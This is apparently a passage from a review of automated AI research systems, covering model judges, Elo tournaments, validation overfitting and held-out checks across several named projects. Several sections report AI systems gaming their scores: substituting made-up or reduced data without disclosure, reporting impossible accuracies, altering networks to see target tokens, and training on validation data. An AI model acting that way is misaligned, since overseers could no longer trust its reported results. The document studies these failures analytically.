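The AI Scientist-v2 (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) gives a model's opinion more influence. The system writes its own starting code and works through four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter. Within each stage it builds a tree of experiments, where each new experiment repairs or refines an earlier one. A language model chooses which working experiment to extend, based on the experiment's measurements, how training went and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a model picks one experiment as the starting point for the next stage.

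This is judged fitness, although the judge receives measured results as well as a description. A second model, which can read images, checks the plots for problems. If it finds any, such as an unclear label, the system treats the experiment as faulty, as it does when the code crashes.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that generated papers scored higher when the search tree contained more experiments. The scores came from an AI reviewer, so they can't show whether the research improved or only became more appealing to a model. A larger tree also uses more computing and gives the system more chances to fix errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's choices.

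The newer AI reviewer combines five reviews into one decision. On ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as the human figure from an earlier NeurIPS experiment. However, the mix of mistakes was very different. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of rejected papers, compared with 17% for humans, and rejected 17% of accepted papers, compared with 52% for humans.

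This trade-off works badly for a search in which most candidates are bad. If one candidate in ten were good enough for the conference, only about 15% of the papers accepted by the AI reviewer would be good enough, compared with about 24% of those accepted by reviewers with the human error rates.

The researchers also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The successful paper reported that a training method had not produced the hoped-for benefit, and the workshop welcomed negative results. The team withdrew the paper after review, as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The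 team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

People had selected the most promising outputs at every stage, checking that the ideas fitted the theme, the code did what it should and the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to find those three. The workshop result therefore shows that the system can produce an acceptable paper, but it doesn't show that the system's own judges can identify one.

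### An experiment on the choice itself

The most direct evidence about selection comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that uses a model to score its experiments. They invented a task that the models could not have seen in training, which was to work out a hidden rule for classifying sequences of coloured shapes.

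In machine learning, researchers should choose a method using training and validation data, then measure it once on separate test data. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five versions whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They asked the system's judge to pick the best version, then reversed only the order of the test scores and asked again. The table shows how often each judge picked the versions with the best and worst training and validation scores, in 200 trials per condition.

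| Version picked | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the test scores reversed, the AI Scientist-v2 picked the version with the worst training and validation scores almost half the time. Some caution about the first-ranked version would have been reasonable, because a method that does well in training and badly on the test may have memorised its training data. But choosing the version with the best test score also inflates that score, as in Smith and Winkler's examples. If five methods are all 70% accurate and researchers test each on a separate set of 1,000 examples, the highest test score will average about 1.7 points too high.

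A program that always kept the highest test score would make the same mistake every time, so the judge's preferences aren't the main problem here. Hiding the test results until the end would prevent the mistake with either kind of evaluator.

Luo and colleagues also looked at how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which they test a method. They offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of the AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist-v2 chose datasets while generating ideas, before it ran any experiments, so its preference for easy ones came from the model's proposals and not from selecting good results. Later selection for high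 scores could still strengthen this preference.

Neither system trained on the test data, and the audit found no sign that either picked whichever measure made its results look best. However, both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and did not always say so in their papers. In four of 20 runs, the AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, although deliberate errors in the labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the system's internal feedback favours quick routes to a high score, but they didn't test this.

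Luo and colleagues also gave a language model a mix of sound projects and projects with known faults. It classified 51% correctly from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it could also read the code and logs. The first AI Scientist's reviewer sees only the text of the paper, so choosing projects by its scores would do little to filter out those with such faults.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

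*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes hypotheses for a scientist's research goal, reviews them, and compares them in pairs in a tournament of simulated debates. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, which serves as its fitness score. Beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. The system then refines or combines the top-ranked hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament.

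Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher Elo ratings than its earlier ones, and the ratings showed no sign of levelling off. Gottweis and colleagues note that Elo is not the direct target of optimisation, but the system uses the ratings to decide what to refine, so the ratings would probably rise even if the judge was poor at assessing quality. Co-Scientist also eventually outscored other models and improved on experts' own best guesses, but both results have the same problem because they were measured by Elo.

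Google's first description of the system, in February 2025, also reported that answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. This supports the ratings, but recognising a correct answer to an exam question may be easier than recognising a good hypothesis that nobody has tested.

For 11 of the goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But if the rankings were random, each system would be expected to average 2.5, and the best of the four would typically average about 2.1. The rankings are therefore no evidence that the experts preferred Co-Scientist. The experts also gave it the highest marks for novelty and impact, 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. Four model judges ranked it first on a larger set of 15 goals. Gottweis and colleagues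 acknowledge that these evaluations were too small for reliable conclusions.

The laboratory results are stronger evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses. In one search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose five of 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. These candidates already had some supporting evidence, and one had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients with advanced disease.

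The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the ranked list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while 180 nanomolar was needed to do the same in non-leukaemia control cells. However, two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive than the control cells, requiring 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. The system also proposed seven drug combinations. The drugs in five of them worked better together than expected in one type of leukaemia cell, and the drugs in three did so in another.

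In a project on liver scarring, experts chose three of the system's top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown models of liver tissue. The system and the experts together found some active drugs, but it is unclear how much the Elo ranking contributed, because the experts chose from the top of the list and the researchers report no comparable tests of low-ranked suggestions.

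The best single example in support of the system's ranking comes from microbiology. A research group had discovered how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published its findings. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts, matched the discovery, so no expert had to pick it out of a list. This is only one case, though, and the researchers knew in advance that the question had an answer.

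### Screening ideas before running them

DeepScientist, a 2025 system that tries to improve on published AI methods, used a model's ratings to decide which ideas to test. It generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100. Of these, 21 led to what its developers counted as progress, or about 2% of the ideas tested and 0.4% of those generated.

Experiments made the final decision, so a bad idea that got through the screening mostly just wasted computing time. Any good ideas among the roughly 3,900 that the system never ran are a less visible loss. To tell whether the screening helped, the 2% success rate has to be compared with that of ideas chosen at random from the same pool. There is reason to doubt that a judge can do much better than random selection from descriptions alone, since even experts' ratings of ideas were mostly weak predictors of how the ideas turned out in practice.

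*Scientist World* (2026) describes a way to make proposals depend on results instead. It turns published papers into tasks that a computer can run, and scores an AI system by how much its method improves on the published one. A small model, trained only on these outcomes, learned to propose ideas for a stronger model to carry out. On the median task outside its training set, its ideas did as well as those of leading models.

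### How newer systems choose their next step

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys what outsiders can check about 24 research systems. Developers released the code for 83% of the systems, but released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They reported a method of checking novelty for 38%. For a third of the systems, they didn't disclose how they selected the results they reported, so a reader can't tell whether a result was the only attempt or the best of hundreds.

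Nine of the systems feed results back into later work, but only CAMEO uses an outside check to drive each step. CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, selects its next experiment using physical measurements. Seven others, including both AI Scientists, rely on internal measurements, benchmark scores or an automated reviewer. The survey found no evidence of how the ninth system's feedback works. In another system, ChatBattery, a laboratory test confirms the final candidate but does not guide the search, much as in Co-Scientist's drug experiments.

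These categories are approximate. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released materials, but on only 60% of those for novelty checks and selection and 50% of those for autonomy. Ding and colleagues also point out that judging novelty one idea at a time can miss repetition, because a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the literature and still be variations on a few themes.

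Researchers also use model judges to measure progress. *EvoSci* (2026) evaluates its system with AI reviewers and a tournament in which a model guesses which of two ideas a leading conference accepted. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares four research systems using several model reviewers. It lists the first AI Scientist as having no built-in reviewer, although Lu and colleagues devoted a section of their 2024 paper to that system's reviewer.

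### Weak models or bad selection

The faults in these systems may come from weak models, in which case they should disappear as models improve. The audit by Beel and colleagues supports this explanation, since many faults appeared with almost no selection. The AI Scientist-v2's bias toward easy datasets also supports it, since the bias was already present in the system's proposals. Lu and colleagues (2026) also found that newer models produced papers with higher ratings, although an AI reviewer gave those ratings.

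The experiment with reversed test scores is the best evidence on the other side. Only the scores changed in the five versions of each project, so the quality of the model that produced the versions can't explain why the judge chose differently. The experiment doesn't show that the final papers were worse as a result, and a stronger judge might have ignored the scores.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have one model produce a large pool of papers under a fixed budget, then select some by the judge's rating and others at random. Experts who didn't know how each paper was selected would check the code and repeat the experiments. If the faults come only from the model, both groups should have about the same share of faulty papers. If selection adds to the problem, the group selected by the judge should have a larger share, and the difference should grow with the size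 of the pool.

Even a mild bias in the judge could have a large effect. Suppose one paper in ten is faulty, and the judge's ratings follow a bell curve but average one standard deviation higher for faulty papers, perhaps because invented results look more impressive. The top-rated paper is then faulty about 34% of the time in a pool of ten and about 53% of the time in a pool of 100. If the judge instead rates faulty papers lower, the top-rated paper is less likely to be faulty as the pool grows.

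Repeating the test with a stronger model would show how much of the problem better models solve. Stronger models should produce fewer faulty papers, but the remaining faults may be harder for a judge to detect. To study inheritance as well, researchers would have to compare entire searches in which the judge chooses which results to build on with searches in which they are chosen at random.

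## Research tasks where only part of the result can be checked

Much research falls between a proof that Lean can check and a paper that only a reader can judge. A computer can measure how accurately a program predicts, and a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds to its target, but people usually want to claim more than that. For each such task, it helps to ask what the search measures, what it leaves to judgment, and whether the winning results can be tested with a held-out check, which is one the search did not use.

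### Picking models by validation score

In machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, entrants receive labelled data, and the organisers rank the entries on a test set whose labels they keep secret. An AI agent that enters has to set aside some of the labelled data it receives, called validation data, to compare the models it builds.

The highest of many validation scores overstates the selected model's accuracy, for the reasons Smith and Winkler gave. If an agent builds 100 models that are all 80% accurate and scores each on a separate set of 1,000 examples, the highest score averages about 83%. In a real search, the models usually share the same examples and make similar mistakes, so the overstatement is smaller.

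*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' validation scores with their real results on 22 past Kaggle competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. Each agent had 24 hours, and succeeded if its final model would have won a medal. With AIDE, an existing agent that always builds on its highest-scoring model, the success rate implied by validation scores rose for the full 24 hours, while the real rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

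The researchers then chose each agent's final model by its test score, which no real entrant could do. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, when the best agent's normal rate was about 47%. Using test scores throughout the search added little or nothing more for an evolutionary agent and a tree-search agent, so nearly all their loss from relying on validation scores came at the final choice. Two greedy agents, which always build on the top scorer, gained 15 and 16.6 points when test scores were used throughout. Part of their loss therefore came from building on the wrong models, as expected when a model with a lucky score can remain the parent for a long time.

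These figures overstate what a better evaluator could recover, because the highest test score is partly due to luck. A simpler remedy is to let an agent submit its three best models by validation score and count only the best result. This would recover about 10 points, though luck inflates that figure too.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, or fitting chance features of the data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Meta, attributed it to inconsistent measurement instead. The earlier agents had split the data and reported their scores themselves, so a model could rank first because of an easy split or a bug in its evaluation code. One bug gave perfect validation scores regardless of the split, and the search then made no further progress.

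In the new system, the researchers divided the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final model. A separate program computed the scores, and the agents never saw the labels in the last two parts. The table shows the average percentile on the human leaderboards of 30 competitions, where higher is better.

| Version of the system | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
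|---|---|---|
| Evolution with fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent attempts with fixed, hidden evaluation | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolution with the agents' own evaluation | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Elsewhere the paper puts the benefit of the new evaluation at 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these averages imply. By either estimate, the new evaluation made more difference than evolution did. Choosing the final model on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data, which is good evidence that the search had not overfitted much. A gap of about 4 points remained between the chosen model and the one with the best test score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting could still appear in longer searches.

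### How many times a search can use the same data

A standard result in statistics explains why a validation set can survive so much use. If researchers fix K models before looking at n validation examples, then with probability 1 − δ every model's validation accuracy is within

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

of its true accuracy. At 95% confidence, 5,000 examples are enough to score a million models to within 4.2 percentage points. With 50 examples the margin is 42 points, which is useless.

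In a search, each new model depends on earlier scores, so the models aren't fixed in advance. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, address this by telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the previous best. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, the guaranteed margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. On eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw the full scores, and neither group overfitted noticeably.

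The researchers could make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score "at all costs". Of 102 record-setting models, 38 then did more than 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples.

Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect inflated validation scores without new data. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, and asked it to rebuild the model. The agent fell short of the original validation score for every one of the 38 inflated models, but for only six of the other 64. A short description has room for most real improvements but not for the quirks of particular validation examples.

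Current agents are still bad at choosing the best candidate in some settings. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tests agents on improving AI systems over repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.2% on its validation questions for the AIME, an American mathematics contest, but 50.8% on the test, where GLM-5.2 scored 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra led on validation for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but scored 13.5% on the test, against 22.4% for Kimi K3. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so chance could explain part of the first reversal.

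The formula above covers only luck in the choice of examples, not flaws in the evaluator.

### Scoring research ideas by running them

When people carried out language models' research ideas, the ideas turned out worse than their descriptions had suggested. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the coding and testing of ideas so that a search could use the results. One call to a language model proposes an idea in words, another writes the code, and the system runs the experiment and returns a score.

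The researchers tried two tasks. In post-training, the goal was to improve on GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, when teaching a small model to solve mathematics problems in a fixed time. The score was the model's highest accuracy on validation problems during training. In pre-training, the goal was to train a small language model to a set level of prediction error as quickly as possible. During the search, the system used the error after 25 minutes of training as a proxy, and the researchers measured the time to reach the target only for the winner.

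| Task | Starting method | Best result from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to target) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The gain of 21 points in accuracy is too large to be luck. The best human result came from a student in a Stanford course, and the search's lead of 0.6 points over it could easily be luck, because the search took the highest of hundreds of scores on the same validation problems. Each of those scores was already the highest from one training run. In pre-training, the human record was still more than nine times as fast as the search's best result.

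The evolutionary search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. Some ideas in each round were new, and the others combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the starting method. On the pre-training task, three rounds of search with GPT-5 clearly beat sampling the same number of ideas from it independently. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to level off early.

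Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to retrain the model that proposed the ideas, based on their scores. On the post-training task, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. Ideas that failed to run scored zero, so the model could raise its average by proposing ideas that were easy to code. If every idea that ran had scored 48%, the same as the starting method, the average would have risen by this much if the share of ideas that ran had gone from 53% to 71%.

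On the pre-training task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start of reinforcement learning and 119 of 128 at the end. Repeating the same few ideas is a poor way to look for discoveries, because one excellent idea is worth more than many safe ones. But the experiment doesn't show that evolution is the better method in general, because the reinforcement learning used Qwen3-30B, a weaker model than the three in the evolutionary search.

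Running an idea doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Several times during development, models changed the network so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues prevented this by having the network predict one token at a time in the final evaluation. For the other task, they put the validation code in a file that the system couldn't change.

The measurements also don't show whether the ideas are new or whether they work elsewhere. Some ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, and Si and colleagues did not try to assess novelty. The winning post-training recipe, which dropped two standard parts of GRPO and tuned the settings precisely, may suit only this small model and set of problems. A run on another model with fresh problems would test this, but Si and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the ideas generalise.

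### Scientific software with a public score

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, which rewrites programs to raise a score on a scientific task. ERA keeps every earlier program and chooses which to rewrite next by rank, with a bonus for programs it has seldom tried. The prompt can include a summary of a published method or a suggestion for combining two such methods. The Google researchers tested many of the highest-scoring programs on new data.

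In one task, a program has to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from many laboratories, removing differences caused by the laboratories' procedures while keeping the biological ones. ERA tuned its programs on one dataset, and the researchers then tested them on the six datasets of a public benchmark, which contain about 1.7 million cells. Of the 87 methods ERA produced, 40 outscored every published method on the leaderboard. Because the search never used those six datasets, this is strong evidence of real improvement, at least as the benchmark's 13 metrics define it.

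The best of the 87 scored 14% higher than the best published method. The researchers chose it by its score on the held-out data, so a little of that gain is probably luck. They also found out why it worked. The program combined two existing methods, and by editing the code by hand they confirmed that the combination was essential to the gain. Scientists can use this explanation elsewhere, which they couldn't do with a leaderboard score alone.

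A second task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states and territories up to three weeks ahead. The researchers tested ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 season. For each period, ERA chose a model using data from the previous six weeks and forecast the weeks that followed. Its average error was 26 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams.

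The replay excluded later weeks when choosing the model, but it was easier than forecasting live. The expert teams used the counts available each week, while the study used data as of 1 May 2025. If those data included later corrections, ERA had an advantage. A live season would be a better test. The paper also reports 14 strategies that beat the official forecast, but that comparison covers only three forecast dates.

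The evidence is weaker for ERA's general forecasting program, which the system tuned on its average score over all 28 datasets in the GIFT-Eval benchmark. The finished program includes features for public holidays in six countries. It was highly competitive on the leaderboard, but this shows less about how it would do on an unfamiliar dataset.

Aygün and colleagues also compared ERA with taking the best of 1,000 independent programs. ERA scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five language models and two tasks. These scores came from the validation data that ERA was optimising for, so they show that ERA is the better optimiser but not that its programs work better on new data. An accurate forecast of admissions may also not explain why they rise, and the researchers distinguish building good predictive software from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories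 and causes.

### Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose

Proofs written in prose have no score like prediction error. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the project behind the 13 successes on 700 Erdős problems. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system built on Gemini, on every problem that a public database then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in prose and includes a model that checks them. People graded the answers that passed this check.

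| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the model verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, including three partial ones | 5 |

The verifier was useful but unreliable. Of the answers it passed, 30% were correct. Across all the problems, the share was 9% if the verifier rejected no correct answers, and higher if it rejected some, which would make the improvement smaller. The team graded only the answers that passed, so nobody can tell whether it rejected any correct ones.

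A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 wrong proofs and left the other 63. Only 13 of those, or 21%, answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 proved something true but mathematically meaningless, usually because Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of a technical term with several accepted meanings. In other cases the website or Erdős's own paper had misstated the problem. These mistakes are the same as the misstatements that experts had to remove in formal proof search, and Feng and colleagues say formal verification would not have helped with them.

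It would not have helped with novelty either. Checking whether a solution was already in the literature, and whether it answered the intended problem, took longer than any other step. This final check reduced the team's count of new solutions from nine to five. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered another. The experts thought none of the five remaining solutions was enough for a research paper on its own, although people and AI systems later extended one into a paper.

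Models have become much better at mathematics since then, but checking their results is still slow. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's release in October 2026 initially contained 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified when they appeared. Within days, fourteen had needed revision and three had been withdrawn for a sign error, which would explain why other sources count 719. Many of the results would be milestones in their areas if correct. The early corrections give only a minimum for the number of errors, because nobody could read that much mathematics in a few days.

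### Protein designs that a laboratory tests

Biologists often want a small protein that binds to a chosen target, for example to block it. Software can score many designs cheaply by predicting their shapes, but only an experiment, called an assay, can show whether a design binds.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding for all five targets in a laboratory test. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives the number of designs that bound as 35 of 322, or 10.9%. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of targets.

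A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two figures are only loosely comparable if the targets differed. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which designs to test, so the 10.9% measures the whole process, not GPT-6.2 alone.

On MotifBench, a benchmark for designing proteins around a given fragment, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the computed criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But the small binding proteins tested in the laboratory came from GPT-6.2, whose three-dimensional designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. No laboratory result yet shows that the newest model's lead carries over. OpenAI also had models redesign parts of existing antibodies, and 66% to 70% of those designs bound. This task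 is easier because it starts from proteins that already bind.

A low hit rate matters less here than in mathematics, because the assay tests each design without an expert having to check it. If every design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a batch of 30 would contain at least one hit about 97% of the time.

In an Anthropic test with a batch of this size, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design software and delivered 30 ranked designs for each of 16 targets. No person changed any design. Two outside laboratories made and tested every design, and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave interpretable measurements. Testing the whole list lets researchers check whether the designs a model ranked higher bind more often, which the Co-Scientist experiments did not allow.

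Binding is also only the first of several properties a drug needs. As oaoage points out, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. A search that selects only for binding gives no reason to expect the candidates it selects to pass those tests.

A search can also score candidates with real laboratory experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which a model proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to choose the next ones. The project reduced the cost of producing protein by 40%. Selecting by real measurements removes the gap between predicted and actual results. But an assay used to pick winners is no longer a held-out check, so the winning recipe needs a fresh run to rule out a lucky measurement.

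### Cost, reuse and coverage

These cases differ most in how many resources the final check takes, how often people can repeat it and how much of the claim it covers.

| Task | Check on the winners | What limits its use | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle models | Secret test labels | Choosing by test score spoils the test | Very little, if the goal is to win the competition |
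| Training recipes | None so far, but another model and dataset could serve | Computing time | Whether the recipe is new and works at larger scale |
| Software for cell data | Datasets the search never used | The number of suitable datasets | Whether the metrics capture the biology |
| Epidemic forecasts | Later weeks | Waiting for them | Why the forecast works |
| Prose proofs | Expert reading | Experts' time | The intended question, novelty and importance |
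| Protein binders | An assay | Laboratory time and money | Whether the protein would be useful |

The more work the final check takes, the more the result depends on the evaluator that comes before it. Feng and colleagues could not have graded 700 answers, so they used a model to reject 488, which nobody read. As with DeepScientist's screening, nobody finds out about good candidates that the evaluator rejects. Grading a small random sample of the rejected answers would help estimate how many were correct. If experts graded 50 of the 488 and found none correct, they could be 95% confident that the model had missed fewer than about 30 correct answers.

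A search scored repeatedly on a fixed test set can gradually learn to exploit its lucky examples. It can't do the same with an assay's random errors, which change with each new sample, or with data that doesn't exist yet, such as next month's hospital admissions. But repeating an assay doesn't remove a consistent error. A protein that sticks to almost anything would seem to bind its target on every run.

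Even a check that is easy to run and repeat supports only the part of a claim that it measures. The scheduling evaluator, for example, never checked for missing transactions. In the Erdős project, perfect proof checking would have raised the share of useful answers from 6.5% to 21%, but attempting more problems of the same kind wouldn't have raised it further.

How much of a research result can be checked depends on what is claimed about it. Si and colleagues' search found a recipe that reached 69.4% on a particular set of problems, and anyone with the code and a suitable computer can confirm that. Someone would have to test the recipe on other models and problems before calling it a better way to train language models. People who know the literature would have to judge whether it teaches researchers anything new.

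## Experiments in making a judged score harder to exploit

Several groups have kept a judged or improvised score and tried to make it harder to exploit. They need a measure other than the judge to tell whether they succeeded, because a search that selects by a judge's score will raise that score whether or not the work improves.

### Breaking the goal into requirements

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, describe MADE, an evolutionary search whose only score comes from a language model. One model turns a vague request into yes-or-no requirements. For a request for a good chart, these might include whether the chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. A second model writes four candidates. A judge marks each requirement 1 or 0 and explains what is missing. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. The best candidates pass unchanged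 into the next generation, and the writing model revises the top half using the judge's comments. The search runs for three rounds.

The main result comes from DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-programming tasks with 365 requirements in total. MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best existing system tested. Evolution accounts for only part of that gap, because MADE's first generation met 48.5%. The number of tasks on which MADE met every requirement fell from two to one during the search, while GPT-Pilot completed three. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they don't suggest that the search produced more finished programs.

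The 39.9% also came from an AI judge, in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DevAI. Three human experts, after debating the cases to agreement, gave GPT-Pilot 29.0%. A simpler model judge gave the same programs 4.1%. Zhao and colleagues don't say who or what graded MADE's programs. If it was the judge that gave GPT-Pilot 39.9%, both figures may be too high, and MADE had the advantage of having already optimised for a model's judgements. If it was a different judge, the two percentages aren't comparable.

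On two other benchmarks, the judge that guided the search also gave the final marks, so the final measure was clearly not independent. Those marks rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on general reasoning tasks and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on charts. The chart marks are less arbitrary than an opinion about novelty, because the judge compared each chart with a reference image. On a fourth benchmark, the share of answers that satisfied every instruction rose from 72% to 95%, but the grader is again unnamed.

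Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge's marks stayed steady when they added noise to the charts or made its replies more random, with an agreement of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a judge can give steady marks and still overrate the same fault every time.

Zhuge and colleagues provide better evidence about what improves a judge, because they compared its verdicts with the experts' consensus. A judge that was only asked whether one system's programs met each requirement agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% when the judge had a map of the project, 82% when it could also read the files and 90% when it could find the relevant ones. Individual experts averaged 86% on the same programs. Giving the judge its earlier verdicts made it less accurate, because one mistake led to others. Showing a judge its own past ratings during a search could cause the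 same problem.

However, nobody had optimised those programs against the judge, and many DevAI requirements are simple factual checks, such as whether an image is in the right folder. A requirement list also has a specification gap, because the score doesn't reward a search for satisfying anything the list omits, as with the scheduler whose evaluator never checked for missing transactions.

### Fitting the judge to known outcomes

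Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, fitted a judge to tasks with known rewards and then used it on tasks where the rewards were hidden. Most of their tests used WebShop, a simulated online shop where a program tries to buy what a customer asked for. The reward runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit. For example, a rug that matched the request in everything but size earned 0.83.

The judge is a program that extracts evidence from the record of a shopping session, gets an assessment from a language model and adjusts the resulting score. Over 20 rounds, another model rewrote this program to reduce its average error on 500 clothing tasks. Teng and colleagues used 300 separate tasks to choose which version to keep, then froze it. For the next 40 rounds, the frozen judge scored and commented on shopping programs as they evolved on 500 tasks involving other goods. Finally, the researchers ran the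 winning programs on 500 new tasks and measured their true rewards, which did not depend on the judge.

| Source of the scores during the search | Average reward on new tasks | Fully correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The program-writing model's own ratings | 0.63 | 25% |
| A judge with a fixed rubric | 0.70 | 37% |
| The evolved judge | 0.79 | 51% |

Each figure is an average over five searches that started from an untrained program. The evolved judge's lead of 0.09 over the fixed rubric is about 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the searches started from a program already optimised for clothing, the lead was 0.025, or about 1.5 standard errors.

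A later series of searches makes the larger result less secure. It used the same tasks and search procedure to test parts of the judge, and programs selected by the evolved judge averaged only 0.69 on new tasks, slightly below the fixed rubric's average in the first series. The later series didn't include the fixed rubric, so the rubric's result might have fallen too. Fitting the judge did help. Programs selected by the original, unfitted judge averaged 0.33, and those selected by a judge with only its prompt rewritten averaged 0.58.

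Teng and colleagues also removed the language model from the finished judge. The remaining evolved code predicted rewards on unseen clothing tasks as accurately as the full judge, with an average error of 0.115 compared with 0.117. The fitting process had largely turned a model judge into an ordinary program that approximates WebShop's scoring rule. In a second test, where a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the judge recovered the exact scoring formula in its first round of evolution.

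This works because the same rule scored the labelled and unlabelled tasks. No such rule is known for good research, and the nearest equivalents are past reviews, citations and scientists' stated preferences. Bao and colleagues trained a model on such preferences, but it learned them only partly.

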